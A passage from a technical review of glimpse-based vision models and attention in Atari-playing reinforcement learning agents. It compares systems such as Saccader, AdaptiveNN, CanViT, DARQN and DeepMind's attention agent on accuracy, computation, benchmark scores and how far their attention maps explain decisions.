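The learning signal is also noisy. In Ba and colleagues' derivation, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This reward has no lower limit. It is −0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and −13.8 for one in a million, so a glimpse that misses the object can cause a very large update, which spreads through the rest of the network. Ba and colleagues instead used a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracted a learned baseline. For house numbers, they also ignored everything after the first wrong digit, which they describe as crucial.

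Finally, the classifier and the policy depend on each other. A poor policy picks patches of grass and sky, the classifier learns little from them, and the policy's reward comes from that classifier. Whitehead and Ballard described this circular problem in 1991. Later systems get around it by giving the classifier useful training before the policy is any good.

### ImageNet from six patches

Elsayed and colleagues train Saccader in three stages, using only the category labels. They first train a convolutional network that makes a separate prediction for each of the 361 positions. Each prediction depends only on a 77-by-77-pixel square, and the network learns to make their average correct.

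In the second stage, the location network learns to visit positions in order of how strongly the classifier responds to them. This gives the policy a sensible starting point without any reward. REINFORCE trains the whole model only in the third stage, with a reward of 1 if the average prediction from six glimpses is correct. Accuracy was clearly lower without the second stage.

The ranking alone produces a mediocre policy because the strongest responses cluster around one or two features, such as an animal's eye. After the third stage, the glimpses covered more varied parts of the object, and accuracy rose faster with each glimpse.

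On a sample of 3,906 ImageNet photographs, Saccader classified 70.1% correctly. Averaging the predictions from all 361 positions gave 72.0%, so restricting the model to a few patches lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. A version of DRAM that Elsayed and colleagues adapted to ImageNet reached 66.6%, and ResNet-50, a common full-image network, reached 76.7%.

The best result, 75.0%, came from a larger version that applied a second, more powerful network to six patches from images of 331 by 331 pixels. The patches overlapped heavily, covering 29% of each image when six patches of that size could cover 70%. Elsayed and colleagues wanted a classifier whose evidence people can inspect, and Saccader achieves this by limiting what the classifier receives. Saccader does not save computation, because the location network processes the whole image first. The larger version processes a reduced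 copy of 50,176 pixels and then six patches of 12,769 pixels each. That is about 127,000 pixels in total, more than the 110,000 in the full image.

### Stopping early

AdaptiveNN, the system in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, reduces computation. First, a network processes a shrunken copy of the image and produces a coarse map of features. At each later step, a policy network picks a location, a large network processes the patch there at full detail, and the model adds the result to the matching area of the map. The model bases its answer on this map, which combines features from the shrunken copy and the patches.

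To make training easier, the system also trains its large network on shrunken whole images, because the network learns slowly from patches alone. It bases the policy's reward on how much each fixation lowers the loss, the classification error that training minimises. Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 after one fixation, drops to 0.3 after a second and stays there after a third. The reductions are 0.5, 1.2 and 0. With a discount factor of 0, the first fixation gets credit only for its own 0.5. With a factor of 0.5, it also gets half of the second reduction, for a total of 1.1, so the policy gets some reward for fixations that prepare for later ones. In the 2014 model, all three fixations would have received the same reward.

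A second small network, the value network, predicts how much more the loss will fall if the model keeps looking. When the prediction drops below a threshold, the model stops and answers. The threshold acts like the penalty per look in the earlier two-door example. Raising it makes the system faster but less accurate, without retraining.

| Task | Full-image network | Accuracy | GFLOPs | GFLOPs for AdaptiveNN at about the same accuracy |
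|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 81.6% | 15.5 | 2.86 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 12.1 | 3.37 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 90.2% | about 76 | about 2.7 |

AdaptiveNN is thus 5.4, 3.6 and 28 times as efficient in the three comparisons. The saving is largest on road scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels, where the sign takes up a tiny area. This fits the idea that selective looking helps most when little of the image matters. However, the traffic-sign test has only 648 validation images, so one percentage point is about six photographs.

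Part of the ImageNet saving comes from stopping early, after fewer looks, on easier images. In *CanViT*, Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) reran the released DeiT-S version of AdaptiveNN with all five looks, including the glance, at every image. It reached 82.3% with 14.5 GFLOPs. They count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while the figures in the table appear to count them as one. On the table's scale, five looks therefore take about 7.2 GFLOPs, roughly half of what DeiT-S needs, even without stopping early.

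None of this reduces sensing, because the glance is a shrunken copy of an image the camera has already captured. Five inputs of 112 by 112 pixels also total about 63,000 pixels, more than the 50,176 in a photograph at the common size of 224 by 224.

In the AdaptiveNN study, training the policy with reinforcement learning produced more accurate models than every other way of choosing locations, especially when the model could take only a few looks. Two methods that make the choice of location smooth enough for backpropagation gained little over random positions.

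### Learning to see before learning where to look

Berreby and colleagues train perception separately from the choice of where to look. Their model, CanViT, learns from glimpses of 128 by 128 pixels at random places and zoom levels, so this stage involves no policy and no reinforcement learning. The model stores information from the glimpses in a canvas, a grid of feature vectors in which every cell corresponds to a fixed part of the scene. It is trained to reproduce, from a few partial views, the output of DINOv3, a strong full-image network that has processed the entire scene at high resolution. This provides a detailed error signal at every glimpse instead of a single reward at the end. Training took about a billion glimpses and 166 hours on one graphics processor.

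Berreby and colleagues then tested CanViT on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have labelled every region. The score, mIoU, is the overlap between a predicted and a true region divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. The best earlier model of this type scored 27.6%. CanViT scored 38.5% after one glimpse of the whole scene, using a twentieth of the computation.

The comparison with DINOv3 itself is closer. The next table compares CanViT, using its finer canvas and a rule that visits uncertain regions first, with DINOv3 at the image size that needs the most similar amount of computation. The CanViT totals assume that every look takes 22.1 GFLOPs, as the first does.

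| CanViT looks | GFLOPs | mIoU | DINOv3 image width | GFLOPs | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 39.6% | 192 pixels | 26 | 35.9% |
| 2 | 44 | 42.2% | 256 pixels | 47 | 40.6% |
| 5 | 111 | 44.7% | 384 pixels | 112 | 44.8% |
| 10 | 221 | 45.6% | 512 pixels | 215 | 47.2% |

CanViT is ahead when computation is scarce, level at five looks, and behind after that. It processes fewer pixels in every row, but most of its early lead comes from the design of the canvas, because it does not choose where to take its first look.

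The trained perception network stays fixed, so Berreby and colleagues could also measure what the choice of location adds. All the rules below start with a view of the full scene.

| Rule for later looks | Two looks | Five looks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the full view | 41.1% | 40.9% |
| Random place and zoom | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Four quarters of the image, in random order | 41.3% | 44.7% |
| Four quarters, most uncertain first | 42.2% | 44.7% |
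| Policy learned by Q-learning, the method behind DQN | 42.7% | 45.0% |

Learned looking beats random looking by about 1.5 points after the second look and 2 points after the fifth. It beats the uncertainty rule by only half a point after the second look and 0.3 after the fifth. The two rules that visit the quarters of the image are level after five looks because both have seen all four quarters by then. Berreby and colleagues trained the policy in under 95 minutes to maximise only the immediate improvement, so a policy that plans ahead, or that trains together with the perception network, might gain more. They conclude that perception, not the choice of viewpoint, held back earlier systems on this task.

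Separate training has the drawback of needing more computation on ImageNet. CanViT reaches 84.5% accuracy, the highest for a model that looks in glimpses. But with three glimpses it scores 83.2% and needs 46 GFLOPs, about three times what AdaptiveNN needs, counted the same way, to reach 82.3%.

### Letting the sensor choose

In *Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (2026), the selection happens inside the camera. Some recent image sensors can stream both a low-resolution view of the whole scene and full-resolution readings of chosen regions. A learned policy uses the low-resolution frames and its past observations to decide which regions the sensor should read at full resolution next.

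The prototype has 200 million pixels. Reading all of them at 30 frames a second and ten bits per pixel would produce 60 gigabits of data every second. AdaptiveNN and CanViT would not reduce this, because they crop their glimpses from an image that is already in memory. In the prototype, pixels outside the chosen regions never leave the sensor at full resolution, which reduces bandwidth as well as later computation. It captured real videos in real time within practical limits on bandwidth and delay. Its mistakes are harder to correct than those of the other systems, which can return to a stored image for detail they missed. If the prototype's policy picks the wrong region of a moving scene, the missed detail is lost.

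### What a path over a still image shows

A photograph does not change between glimpses, so looking at a part of it late reveals the same thing as looking at it early. Berreby and colleagues point out that with perfect perception and memory, a careless policy and a clever one would reach the same accuracy after enough glimpses. On a still image, a policy therefore mostly learns which parts to inspect first, since the model may have to stop soon.

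Order can also matter because memory is imperfect. CanViT scored 45.9% when it took 21 views from coarse to fine, and 42.9% when it took the same views from fine to coarse. The model interprets each view using what its canvas holds, and a close-up of fur is easier to interpret once the canvas holds an animal. A path therefore reflects how one model's memory works as well as what the image contains.

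The path of glimpses depends on the task. Ba and colleagues trained DRAM to name a pair of digits and, separately, to add two digits. On the addition task its glimpses moved back and forth between the digits, and on the naming task they followed a quite different pattern. A policy that simply moved towards the most ink would not be expected to change in this way.

How much a path explains about the answer depends on what else the model received. Saccader is the clearest case because its classifier uses only the chosen patches. A separate full-image network lost more accuracy when Elsayed and colleagues blacked out those patches than when they blacked out patches chosen by other rules, so the patches contain important evidence. But Saccader's location network sees the whole photograph, so it could in principle recognise the object and then select patches that lead the classifier to the same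 answer. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the selection remains hard to interpret.

AdaptiveNN's paths are weaker evidence of how it reached its answers. In Berreby and colleagues' rerun, it classified 74.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly from the glance alone and 82.3% after all five looks. So for most photographs, the path shows where the model looked after it could already name the object. When AdaptiveNN learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays labelled only as positive or negative, its fixations matched the areas that radiologists had marked. The fixations are therefore useful for showing a doctor where to look, but the match does not establish that the model's diagnosis depended on them.

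The width of the view affects this too. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) uses a multi-level recurrent attention model, in which a lower recurrent layer processes each glimpse and chooses the next location while a higher one accumulates evidence for the label. This reverses the roles of DRAM's two layers. The model trains on image classification, so any pattern in its fixations has to come from that task. The paper's hypothesis is that the model's paths most resemble human ones when the field of view is moderately narrow. If the model sees too little, it has no basis for choosing where to look next, but if it sees too much, it can recognise the image without exploring, and its path is then weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

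Still images also don't require a model to decide when to look. The AdaptiveNN study put its system into a robot controller, where it cut computation by a factor of 4.4 to 5.9 at equal performance and tended to take more fixations before precise movements. Even there, the model looks at parts of a single captured frame and the robot moves only after the fixations end, so the model never has to stop watching one moving object to follow another.

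## The deep attention recurrent Q-network on Atari games

In *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) added attention to an agent that plays Atari games. They built two versions of the agent, known as DARQN, one with soft attention and one with hard attention. Both versions receive the complete screen at every step, so their attention weights what the agent has already sensed.

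### The plain and recurrent Q-networks

The deep attention recurrent Q-network (DARQN) extends the deep Q-network (DQN), the usual baseline on Atari. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), DQN takes the last four frames as input, each 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers turn them into a 7-by-7 grid of features, a layer of 512 units takes the whole grid as input, and an output layer estimates the return of each joystick action.

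DQN learns by adjusting its estimates toward targets that include the reward it received. Suppose it estimates that moving left is worth 2.0. It moves left, receives a reward of 1, and estimates that the best next action is worth 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate for moving left. To stabilise training, the agent learns from randomly drawn past experiences instead of consecutive ones, and it computes the targets with an older copy of the network. After 50 million steps, DQN exceeded 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

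DQN takes four frames as input because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) gave their agent, DRQN, one frame at a time and replaced DQN's 512-unit layer with an LSTM, so that motion had to be inferred from memory of earlier frames. DRQN scored 2,875 on Frostbite, compared with DQN's 519, but only 3,269 on Beam Rider, compared with DQN's 6,923. Across their games, they found no systematic advantage over stacking frames.

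### From 49 locations to one vector

DARQN also receives one frame per step. Its convolutional network outputs a 7-by-7 grid with 256 features per cell, which gives 49 location vectors, v_1 to v_49. Based on the filter sizes, each vector describes a square of 36 by 36 pixels, and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, so a pixel near the centre of the screen lies in 16 to 25 squares.

A small attention network scores every location from its vector and the LSTM's previous hidden state h_(t−1):

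score_i = a · tanh(B·v_i + W·h_(t−1) + b) + c

Here a, b, c, B and W are learned, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. A softmax turns the 49 scores into weights g_i, and the soft version takes the weighted sum z = Σ g_i·v_i. This context vector has 256 numbers and is all that the LSTM receives from the current frame. The LSTM combines it with its memory to produce a new hidden state, and an output layer uses that state to estimate the value of each action. The hidden state also helps determine the weights at the next step. Every operation is smooth, so DQN's learning rule trains the whole network by backpropagation.

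The hard version draws one location according to these weights and passes only that location's vector to the LSTM. Sorokin and colleagues train its attention network with a form of REINFORCE that uses the Q-learning target Y (2.485 in the example above) in place of the final return and a prediction G of that target as the baseline. They report that locations become more likely to be chosen when the result is better than expected. The published formula multiplies by G − Y, which would make them less likely, so the sign is probably a misprint. To reduce noise, they compute the context vector with soft attention on a random half of the steps. They also start the hard version with convolutional weights from the trained soft one.

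### Fewer parameters, more arithmetic

On Seaquest, DQN has 1,693,362 parameters, the hard DARQN 845,428 and the soft DARQN 845,171. About 95% of DQN's parameters are in the layer that takes the whole grid as input. DARQN doesn't need that layer because its LSTM receives 256 numbers instead of the whole grid. Sorokin and colleagues report the same count for DRQN as for DQN, which seems too low, since a standard LSTM with 512 units and the full grid as input would have about 7.5 million parameters.

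Judging by the layer sizes, DARQN needs about 14.5 million multiplications per decision and DQN about 9.4 million, although they also expected attention to reduce the number of operations. DARQN needs more because its last convolutional layer has four times as many filters and its attention network scores all 49 locations. Hard attention doesn't reduce the count, because it computes all 49 vectors before discarding 48.

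### Scores on five games

Sorokin and colleagues trained each model for 5 million steps and tested it after every 50,000. The table shows the best of the 100 test results, as an average score per game.

| Game | Soft DARQN | Hard DARQN | DRQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 7,263 | 3,005 | 1,421 | 1,284 |
| Gopher | 5,356 | 2,510 | 3,512 | 1,976 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 128 | 181 | 197 |
| Space Invaders | 650 | 558 | 571 | 916 |
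| Breakout | 11 | 20 | 72 | 241 |

The network with soft attention scored 5.7 times as high as DQN on Seaquest and 2.7 times as high on Gopher. It matched DQN on Tutankham, but scored about 30% lower on Space Invaders and far lower on Breakout.

Human-normalised scores make this record look weaker. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists scores for random play and a human reference on all five games. On that scale, the soft agent's gain on Seaquest is from 3% to 17% of human performance, while its loss on Breakout is from 831% to 32%. The median over the five games is 109% for DRQN, 80% for DQN, 64% for the hard DARQN and 33% for the soft one. Both the median and the impression that attention helps depend heavily on which five games the researchers picked.

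### Why Breakout went wrong

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained their LSTM on sequences that were too short. Training a recurrent network involves unrolling it, which means running it over several consecutive steps and passing the error back through all of them. They had unrolled DARQN over four steps and reset its memory to zero at the start of each sequence. They repeated the Breakout experiment with ten steps. Both versions of DARQN improved somewhat, but neither reached DQN's score.

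The weighted sum may be part of the problem, because adding up the location vectors discards their positions. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, which describes a later agent that adds position codes to avoid it. If one vector describes a ball and another describes the paddle, their sum is the same whether the ball is to the left or the right of the paddle. A single vector describes their relative position only when one 36-pixel square contains both, but a paddle player needs this information early, while there is still time to move.

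Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, tested the effect of summing over locations in their own attention agent. The sum lowered its scores on all six games, from 624 to 520 on Breakout and from 2,440 to 1,150 on Seaquest. They, too, suggest that the agent loses track of the ball and the paddle.

However, the same study shows that the sum alone does not make an agent fail on Breakout. Nikulin and colleagues also built a version of DARQN without the LSTM, gave it four stacked frames and trained it for 50 million steps with a different learning algorithm. It scored 601 on Breakout, close to the plain network's 618. A possible explanation for both results is that with four frames, the convolutional filters can detect the ball's direction inside each square, and the sum preserves that direction. With one frame, DARQN has to infer direction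 by comparing the ball's positions over time, but the sum has removed most of the information about position. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the longer training could also account for the difference.

### Why the submarine never resurfaced

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that shoots enemies and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The hard agent never learned to resurface regularly, which limited how long it could survive. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to the learning rule, which tends to produce a strategy that is better than similar ones but far from the best.

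The value of information could explain how an agent gets stuck here. Looking at the oxygen gauge has no value to an agent that never surfaces, because no reading would change what it does. In turn, an agent that rarely looks at the gauge has little chance to learn when to surface. The soft agent is less likely to get stuck, because its context vector always includes some information from the gauge, and backpropagation can directly increase the weight on it. The hard agent has to sample the right location first and then learn from a noisy signal whether looking there was useful. Worse visual features don't explain the gap, since the hard agent started with the soft agent's convolutional weights.

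The published equations also have a weakness that Sorokin and colleagues do not discuss. They compute the baseline G from the hidden state after the look, so G already takes into account what the agent saw. Suppose that looking at the gauge leads to an average target of 3, looking elsewhere leads to 2, and the agent does each half the time. A baseline computed before the look would settle at 2.5, and the updates would favour the gauge. A baseline computed afterwards learns to predict 3 in one case and 2 in the other. As its predictions become more accurate, the average difference between target and baseline shrinks to zero in both cases, and the attention network no longer learns which look is better.

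### What five games can establish

Besides using attention, DARQN differs from DQN by having an LSTM, receiving one frame instead of four, and using a wider last convolutional layer. DRQN is the closer comparison, and the soft-attention DARQN beats it on every game except Breakout. But DRQN ran on different software and updated its weights at every step, while DARQN updated once every four steps. The extra updates may have helped or hurt DRQN, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from attention.

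The scores in the table also come from training runs a tenth as long as those in the original DQN study, when the plain network was far from its final level. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists 5,286 on Seaquest and 8,520 on Gopher for the fully trained DQN, roughly four times the baseline scores in the table. The soft DARQN still beats the fully trained DQN on Seaquest. On Gopher it scores well below it, so its lead over the baseline in the table may only reflect faster early learning.

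Reporting the best of 100 tests inflates every score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the highest score during training is a biased estimate of an agent's ability and hides whether learning was stable. If an agent's skill stayed constant and its results varied randomly around it, the best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. This bias favours agents with erratic results. It cannot explain a gap as wide as 11 against 241, but it could easily explain 558 against 571.

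Sorokin and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. Nikulin and colleagues trained each of their agents five times, and their version of DARQN without recurrence scored below the plain network on all six games. On Seaquest it scored 1,453 to the plain network's 1,920, so the large gain did not reappear. The agent that Mott and colleagues built, which has an LSTM, did far outscore its baselines on Seaquest, but it trailed them on Breakout. These results suggest that the Seaquest gain is real for some recurrent designs, but they do not support a general advantage for attention. Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, also found no systematic increase in performance from DARQN.

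### What the highlighted regions mean

Sorokin and colleagues also presented attention as a way to see what the agent focuses on. They projected the 49 weights back onto the screen through layers that mirror the convolutional network. For the soft agent, the bright area in the resulting pictures follows the ball's path in Breakout. In Seaquest, it covers the oxygen gauge while the submarine is submerged and moves to the submarine as it rises.

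These pictures show which location vectors received large weights in the sum. They do not show where the agent gathers information, because the convolutional network has already processed the whole screen. Each vector covers 18% of the screen, so a bright area around the ball does not establish that the ball itself mattered. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, call DARQN's pictures vague. They also show that stretching a small attention map over the screen causes errors, because the squares that the vectors cover overlap. On DARQN's grid, stretching would place a corner cell's weight 12 pixels too close to the corner, both horizontally and vertically, on a screen 84 pixels wide.

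A large weight does not guarantee a large influence either. Each location adds its weight times its vector to the sum, so a location with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 20 contributes more than one with a weight of 0.4 and a vector of length 1. The LSTM's memory also affects the action, but the picture of attention for the current frame does not show it.

The hard agent's pictures support a stronger claim because, on steps where it draws a single location, nothing outside that 36-pixel square can enter the LSTM from the current frame. An object elsewhere on the screen can still affect the action through the agent's memory of earlier frames and through the scores that determined which location the agent was likely to draw.

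## Attention driven by the agent's own queries

Like DARQN, the agent that Mott and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2019 applies soft attention to Atari frames, but it keeps track of positions and takes four weighted sums per frame instead of one. At every step a recurrent network, the controller, produces four query vectors and receives a short answer to each. A frame can influence the agent's actions only through this bottleneck. Mott and colleagues wanted to use maps of the weights to see which information the agent uses.

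They also tested attention on more games than anyone before them. Nikulin and colleagues compared ten attention designs for reinforcement learning, including their own, and found that this one had results on 57 Atari games and the others on ten at most.

### From a frame to four answers

At each step the agent receives a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. The vision core, made up of two convolutional layers and a convolutional LSTM, turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 numbers per cell. A convolutional LSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory is a grid, so each cell can store information about the history of its part of the screen.

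The agent splits the 128 numbers in each cell into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. It then appends the same 64 fixed numbers, called the spatial basis, to both the key and the value to encode the cell's position. This gives each cell a key K of 72 numbers and a value V of 184.

The controller is a separate LSTM with 256 units. A small network turns the controller's state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers each, the same length as a key. For query n, the cell in row i and column j receives the score

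score^n_ij = Σ_l q^n_l · K_ijl

where l runs over the 72 numbers. A softmax over all 540 cells turns the scores into weights A^n_ij, and the answer is the weighted sum of the values:

a^n_c = Σ_ij A^n_ij · V_ijc

Here c runs over the 184 numbers in a value. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Lovering (2019) explains in notes on a reimplementation of the agent that the softmax is computed separately for each query. Each query therefore has its own attention map, which sums to one.

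The four answers contain 736 numbers, compared with 69,120 in the vision core's grid. The controller receives the answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and outputs a probability for each joystick action and an estimate of the return. As with the soft DARQN, backpropagation can train the whole agent.

The agent forms its queries before it processes the current frame, so a new object can get a large weight only if its key or position matches one of those queries. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention, in contrast to bottom-up attention, where the image alone determines the weights. DARQN's attention was also top-down in this sense.

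### "Where" and "what" queries

The spatial basis consists of wave patterns across the grid. One of its 64 channels, for example, has the value

S_ij = cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w)

in row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns, where u and v set how quickly the pattern repeats in each direction.

An example with three screen cells in a row shows how queries use these numbers. Let x be 0 at the left edge, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the right edge. Suppose that each cell's key and value both hold three numbers, an enemy indicator (1 if the cell contains an enemy, 0 if it doesn't) and two position channels. The only enemy is at the left edge.

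| Cell | Enemy | cos(πx) | cos(2πx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The query (5, 0, 0) matches enemies regardless of position. The scores are 5, 0 and 0, so the left cell gets a weight of 0.987 and the other two get 0.007 each. The position part of the answer is (0.98, 0.99), close to the left cell's code of (1, 1), which gives the controller the enemy's location. The query (0, 0, −5) matches the middle cell whether or not it contains an enemy, and that cell gets almost all of the weight. The enemy channel of the answer is close to 0, which indicates that the middle is empty.

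The strip also shows why the basis needs several wave patterns. With enemies at both edges, the query (5, 0, 0) gives each edge about half the weight, and the cos(πx) channel of the answer averages to 0. A single enemy in the middle also gives 0. The cos(2πx) channel distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.99 with enemies at the edges and −0.97 with one in the middle.

Queries can mix content and position, for instance to find enemies in the top left corner. Mott and colleagues measured how much each contributed by splitting each attention score into the part from the content channels and the part from the spatial basis. In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon for cars and relied more on content once it was tracking one. Another relied mostly on position and covered the road just ahead of the player's car. A third followed the player's car and the score display, mostly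 by content.

This agent reached 2,284% of human performance on Breakout, where DARQN reached about 32%. Much longer training and a different learning algorithm probably explain part of the difference. Nikulin and colleagues suggested the spatial basis as a remedy for their own agent's loss of position, but neither they nor Mott and colleagues compared agents with and without it.

### Scores on 57 games

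Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and compared it with two baselines that have a deeper convolutional network and no attention. In the feedforward baseline, this network produces the action directly, while the LSTM baseline adds a recurrent layer of 256 units. The last column of the table gives the number of games on which each design scored below 10% of human performance.

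| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1,479.5% | 6 |
| LSTM baseline | 45.0% | 1,222.0% | 20 |
| Attention agent | 407.1% | 1,649.0% | 11 |

The feedforward baseline is the more useful comparison for the attention agent. The LSTM baseline is more similar to the attention agent, since both have a recurrent controller, but it performed too poorly to be informative. It scored 2% on Pong, where the other two agents reached 118%. Recurrence alone can't explain the low score, because the attention agent has two recurrent parts. Mott and colleagues describe a search for good training settings only for the attention agent, so the LSTM baseline may have had unsuitable ones.

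The attention agent beat that baseline on 26 games, lost on 26 and tied on 5. Its median is higher because it exceeded 400% on 29 games, while the baseline did so on 25. Many of the differences between the two are very large, in both directions.

| Game | Feedforward baseline | Attention agent |
|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 39.8% | 1,844.3% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 1,138.9% |
| Asteroids | 75.3% | 626.3% |
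| Seaquest | 8.5% | 546.5% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 12.3% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 0.7% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 0.6% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 2.1% |

Chopper Command alone lowers the attention agent's mean by 103 percentage points relative to the baseline. The failure on Battle Zone is surprising because it was one of the six games Mott and colleagues used to choose their training settings. A bottleneck of this kind seems to help a great deal on some games and prevent learning on others, and the published results don't explain which games fall into which group.

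The advantage also disappeared when one agent had to learn all 57 games at once. The median was 26.4% for the attention agent and 31.7% for the feedforward baseline.

### What the controller's queries contribute

The baselines differ from the agent in many ways, including the vision network and the memory. In a second experiment, which isolates the queries, Mott and colleagues trained two variants of their agent on seven games, for two billion steps per game. One variant used four learned queries that stayed the same at every step. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the length, or norm, of its key. The controllers in both variants received the answers and could remember them, but could not influence which information came next.

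| Game | Fixed queries | Key norms | Controller's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 225.7% | 547.5% | 903.6% |
| Asteroids | 88.0% | 126.4% | 541.1% |
| Berzerk | 285.3% | 334.1% | 1,153.9% |
| Enduro | 274.8% | 274.5% | 274.7% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 198.4% | 199.6% | 414.3% |
| Seaquest | 1,435.9% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| Space Invaders | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% | 3,512.8% |
| Median | 274.7% | 274.5% | 541.1% |
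| Mean | 615.2% | 561.0% | 975.5% |

The individual games are better evidence for top-down control than the medians. The medians suggest that it doubles performance, but that exact factor depends on which games were chosen, because both of the lower medians are the scores on Enduro, where all three agents tie. On five of the games, the agent with its own queries scored between 1.5 and 6 times as high as either variant. These results are the clearest support in the study for letting an agent's memory guide its attention, and they fit the earlier example of the two doors, where the best next look depends on what the agent has already learned.

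Seaquest is the exception. Mott and colleagues suggest that its enemies appear in such regular patterns that the game requires little sequential decision-making. That would explain why fixed queries are enough, but not why the variant with key norms, which also has no top-down control, scored only 49.4%. It is also hard to explain why the agent with top-down queries scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main experiment, 19 times its score here. Results for this game evidently vary widely between training runs or setups, so the agent's large gain over the baselines and its large loss to fixed queries may both be partly luck. Scores on the other six games agree much better across the two experiments.

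### Scanning ahead and tripwires

In most games the agent attends to things a player would care about, such as the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score. Mott and colleagues also describe two patterns that are more elaborate.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, where the screen is a map of a maze, one region of high attention moves along the corridors that the character could take next. When a ghost is in the way, either the attention or the character switches to a different path.

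In games with balls and projectiles, the attention settles on a spot that an object will have to cross. In Breakout it is first spread around the ball, then narrows to a line, and the paddle moves when the ball crosses that line. In Space Invaders the attention rests on a spot on each side of the player's ship, and when a bullet reaches one of them, the ship moves the other way. Mott and colleagues call these spots tripwires and suggest that the agent places them far enough away to have time to react.

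A tripwire is a sensible use of limited attention because a bullet matters to the next action only when it is close enough to require a dodge, so looking at the place where that happens has a high value of information. An attention map from attention built into the agent can also show that the agent is monitoring an empty spot, and that the emptiness may be part of the reason for its action. A saliency map made by altering parts of the image would show little there, since blurring empty space changes almost nothing.

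These patterns come from videos and selected frames, though. Mott and colleagues did not count how often a dodge follows a crossing, or move the bullets or the attention to test whether the dodge depends on the crossing. An agent that dodges when a bullet is near, and whose attention happens to rest on the dangerous area, could produce the same frames.

### Three checks on the maps

Mott and colleagues tested their maps in three ways. In one, they drew an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, coming from the left at the start of the game, which never happens in training. The fish existed only in the image, so the agent could not destroy it. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away, and when the fish was still there it turned back and fired again. Since the fish was the only thing that changed, it must have caused the shots, so the agent was not merely replaying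 a memorised routine. The test is weaker evidence about attention, because an agent without attention might also have fired at the fish. A stricter version would have compared how the agent responded to fish it attended to and fish it did not.

The second check tested whether small weights matter. A map can look like one bright spot even when much of the answer comes from elsewhere. If one cell has a weight of 0.3, another has 0.2 and 500 others have 0.001 each, the 500 dim cells supply half the total weight. Mott and colleagues therefore set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest and let the trained agents play 15 games in each condition.

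| Game | Score with the cut-off, relative to the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The agents kept most of their performance, so they did not depend heavily on the cells with low attention weight. However, the uncertainties are wide enough that a loss of a fifth on Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man could have gone undetected. The check is also weak for the more diffuse maps that some queries produced, because when a query spreads its weight evenly, every cell is close to the maximum and the cut-off removes nothing.

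For the third check, Mott and colleagues used a standard saliency method. They let the agent play more than 200 frames normally, then presented the last frame repeatedly, blurring a different small area each time. The resulting changes in the action probabilities and the estimated return show how much the policy and the value depend on each area. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy was most sensitive to blurring around the character, an area that one of the queries also covered. The estimated return was sensitive to blurring along the corridors that another query was scanning, whereas in the baseline agent it was sensitive mostly to blurring of the displayed score.

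This is evidence that the bright areas affect the agent's output and that different queries serve different purposes. But the paper judges the agreement by eye from example pictures and doesn't measure how well the maps match across games. The method also blurs only the newest frame, so it can't detect information that the agent took from the previous 200.

### What the vision core can hide

None of the three checks rules out the possibility that the information in a bright cell came from elsewhere in the frame, a problem that also affected DARQN's maps. The vision core processes the entire frame before the queries select anything, so information can move between cells. This agent's vision core also has its own memory, which lets information spread further over time.

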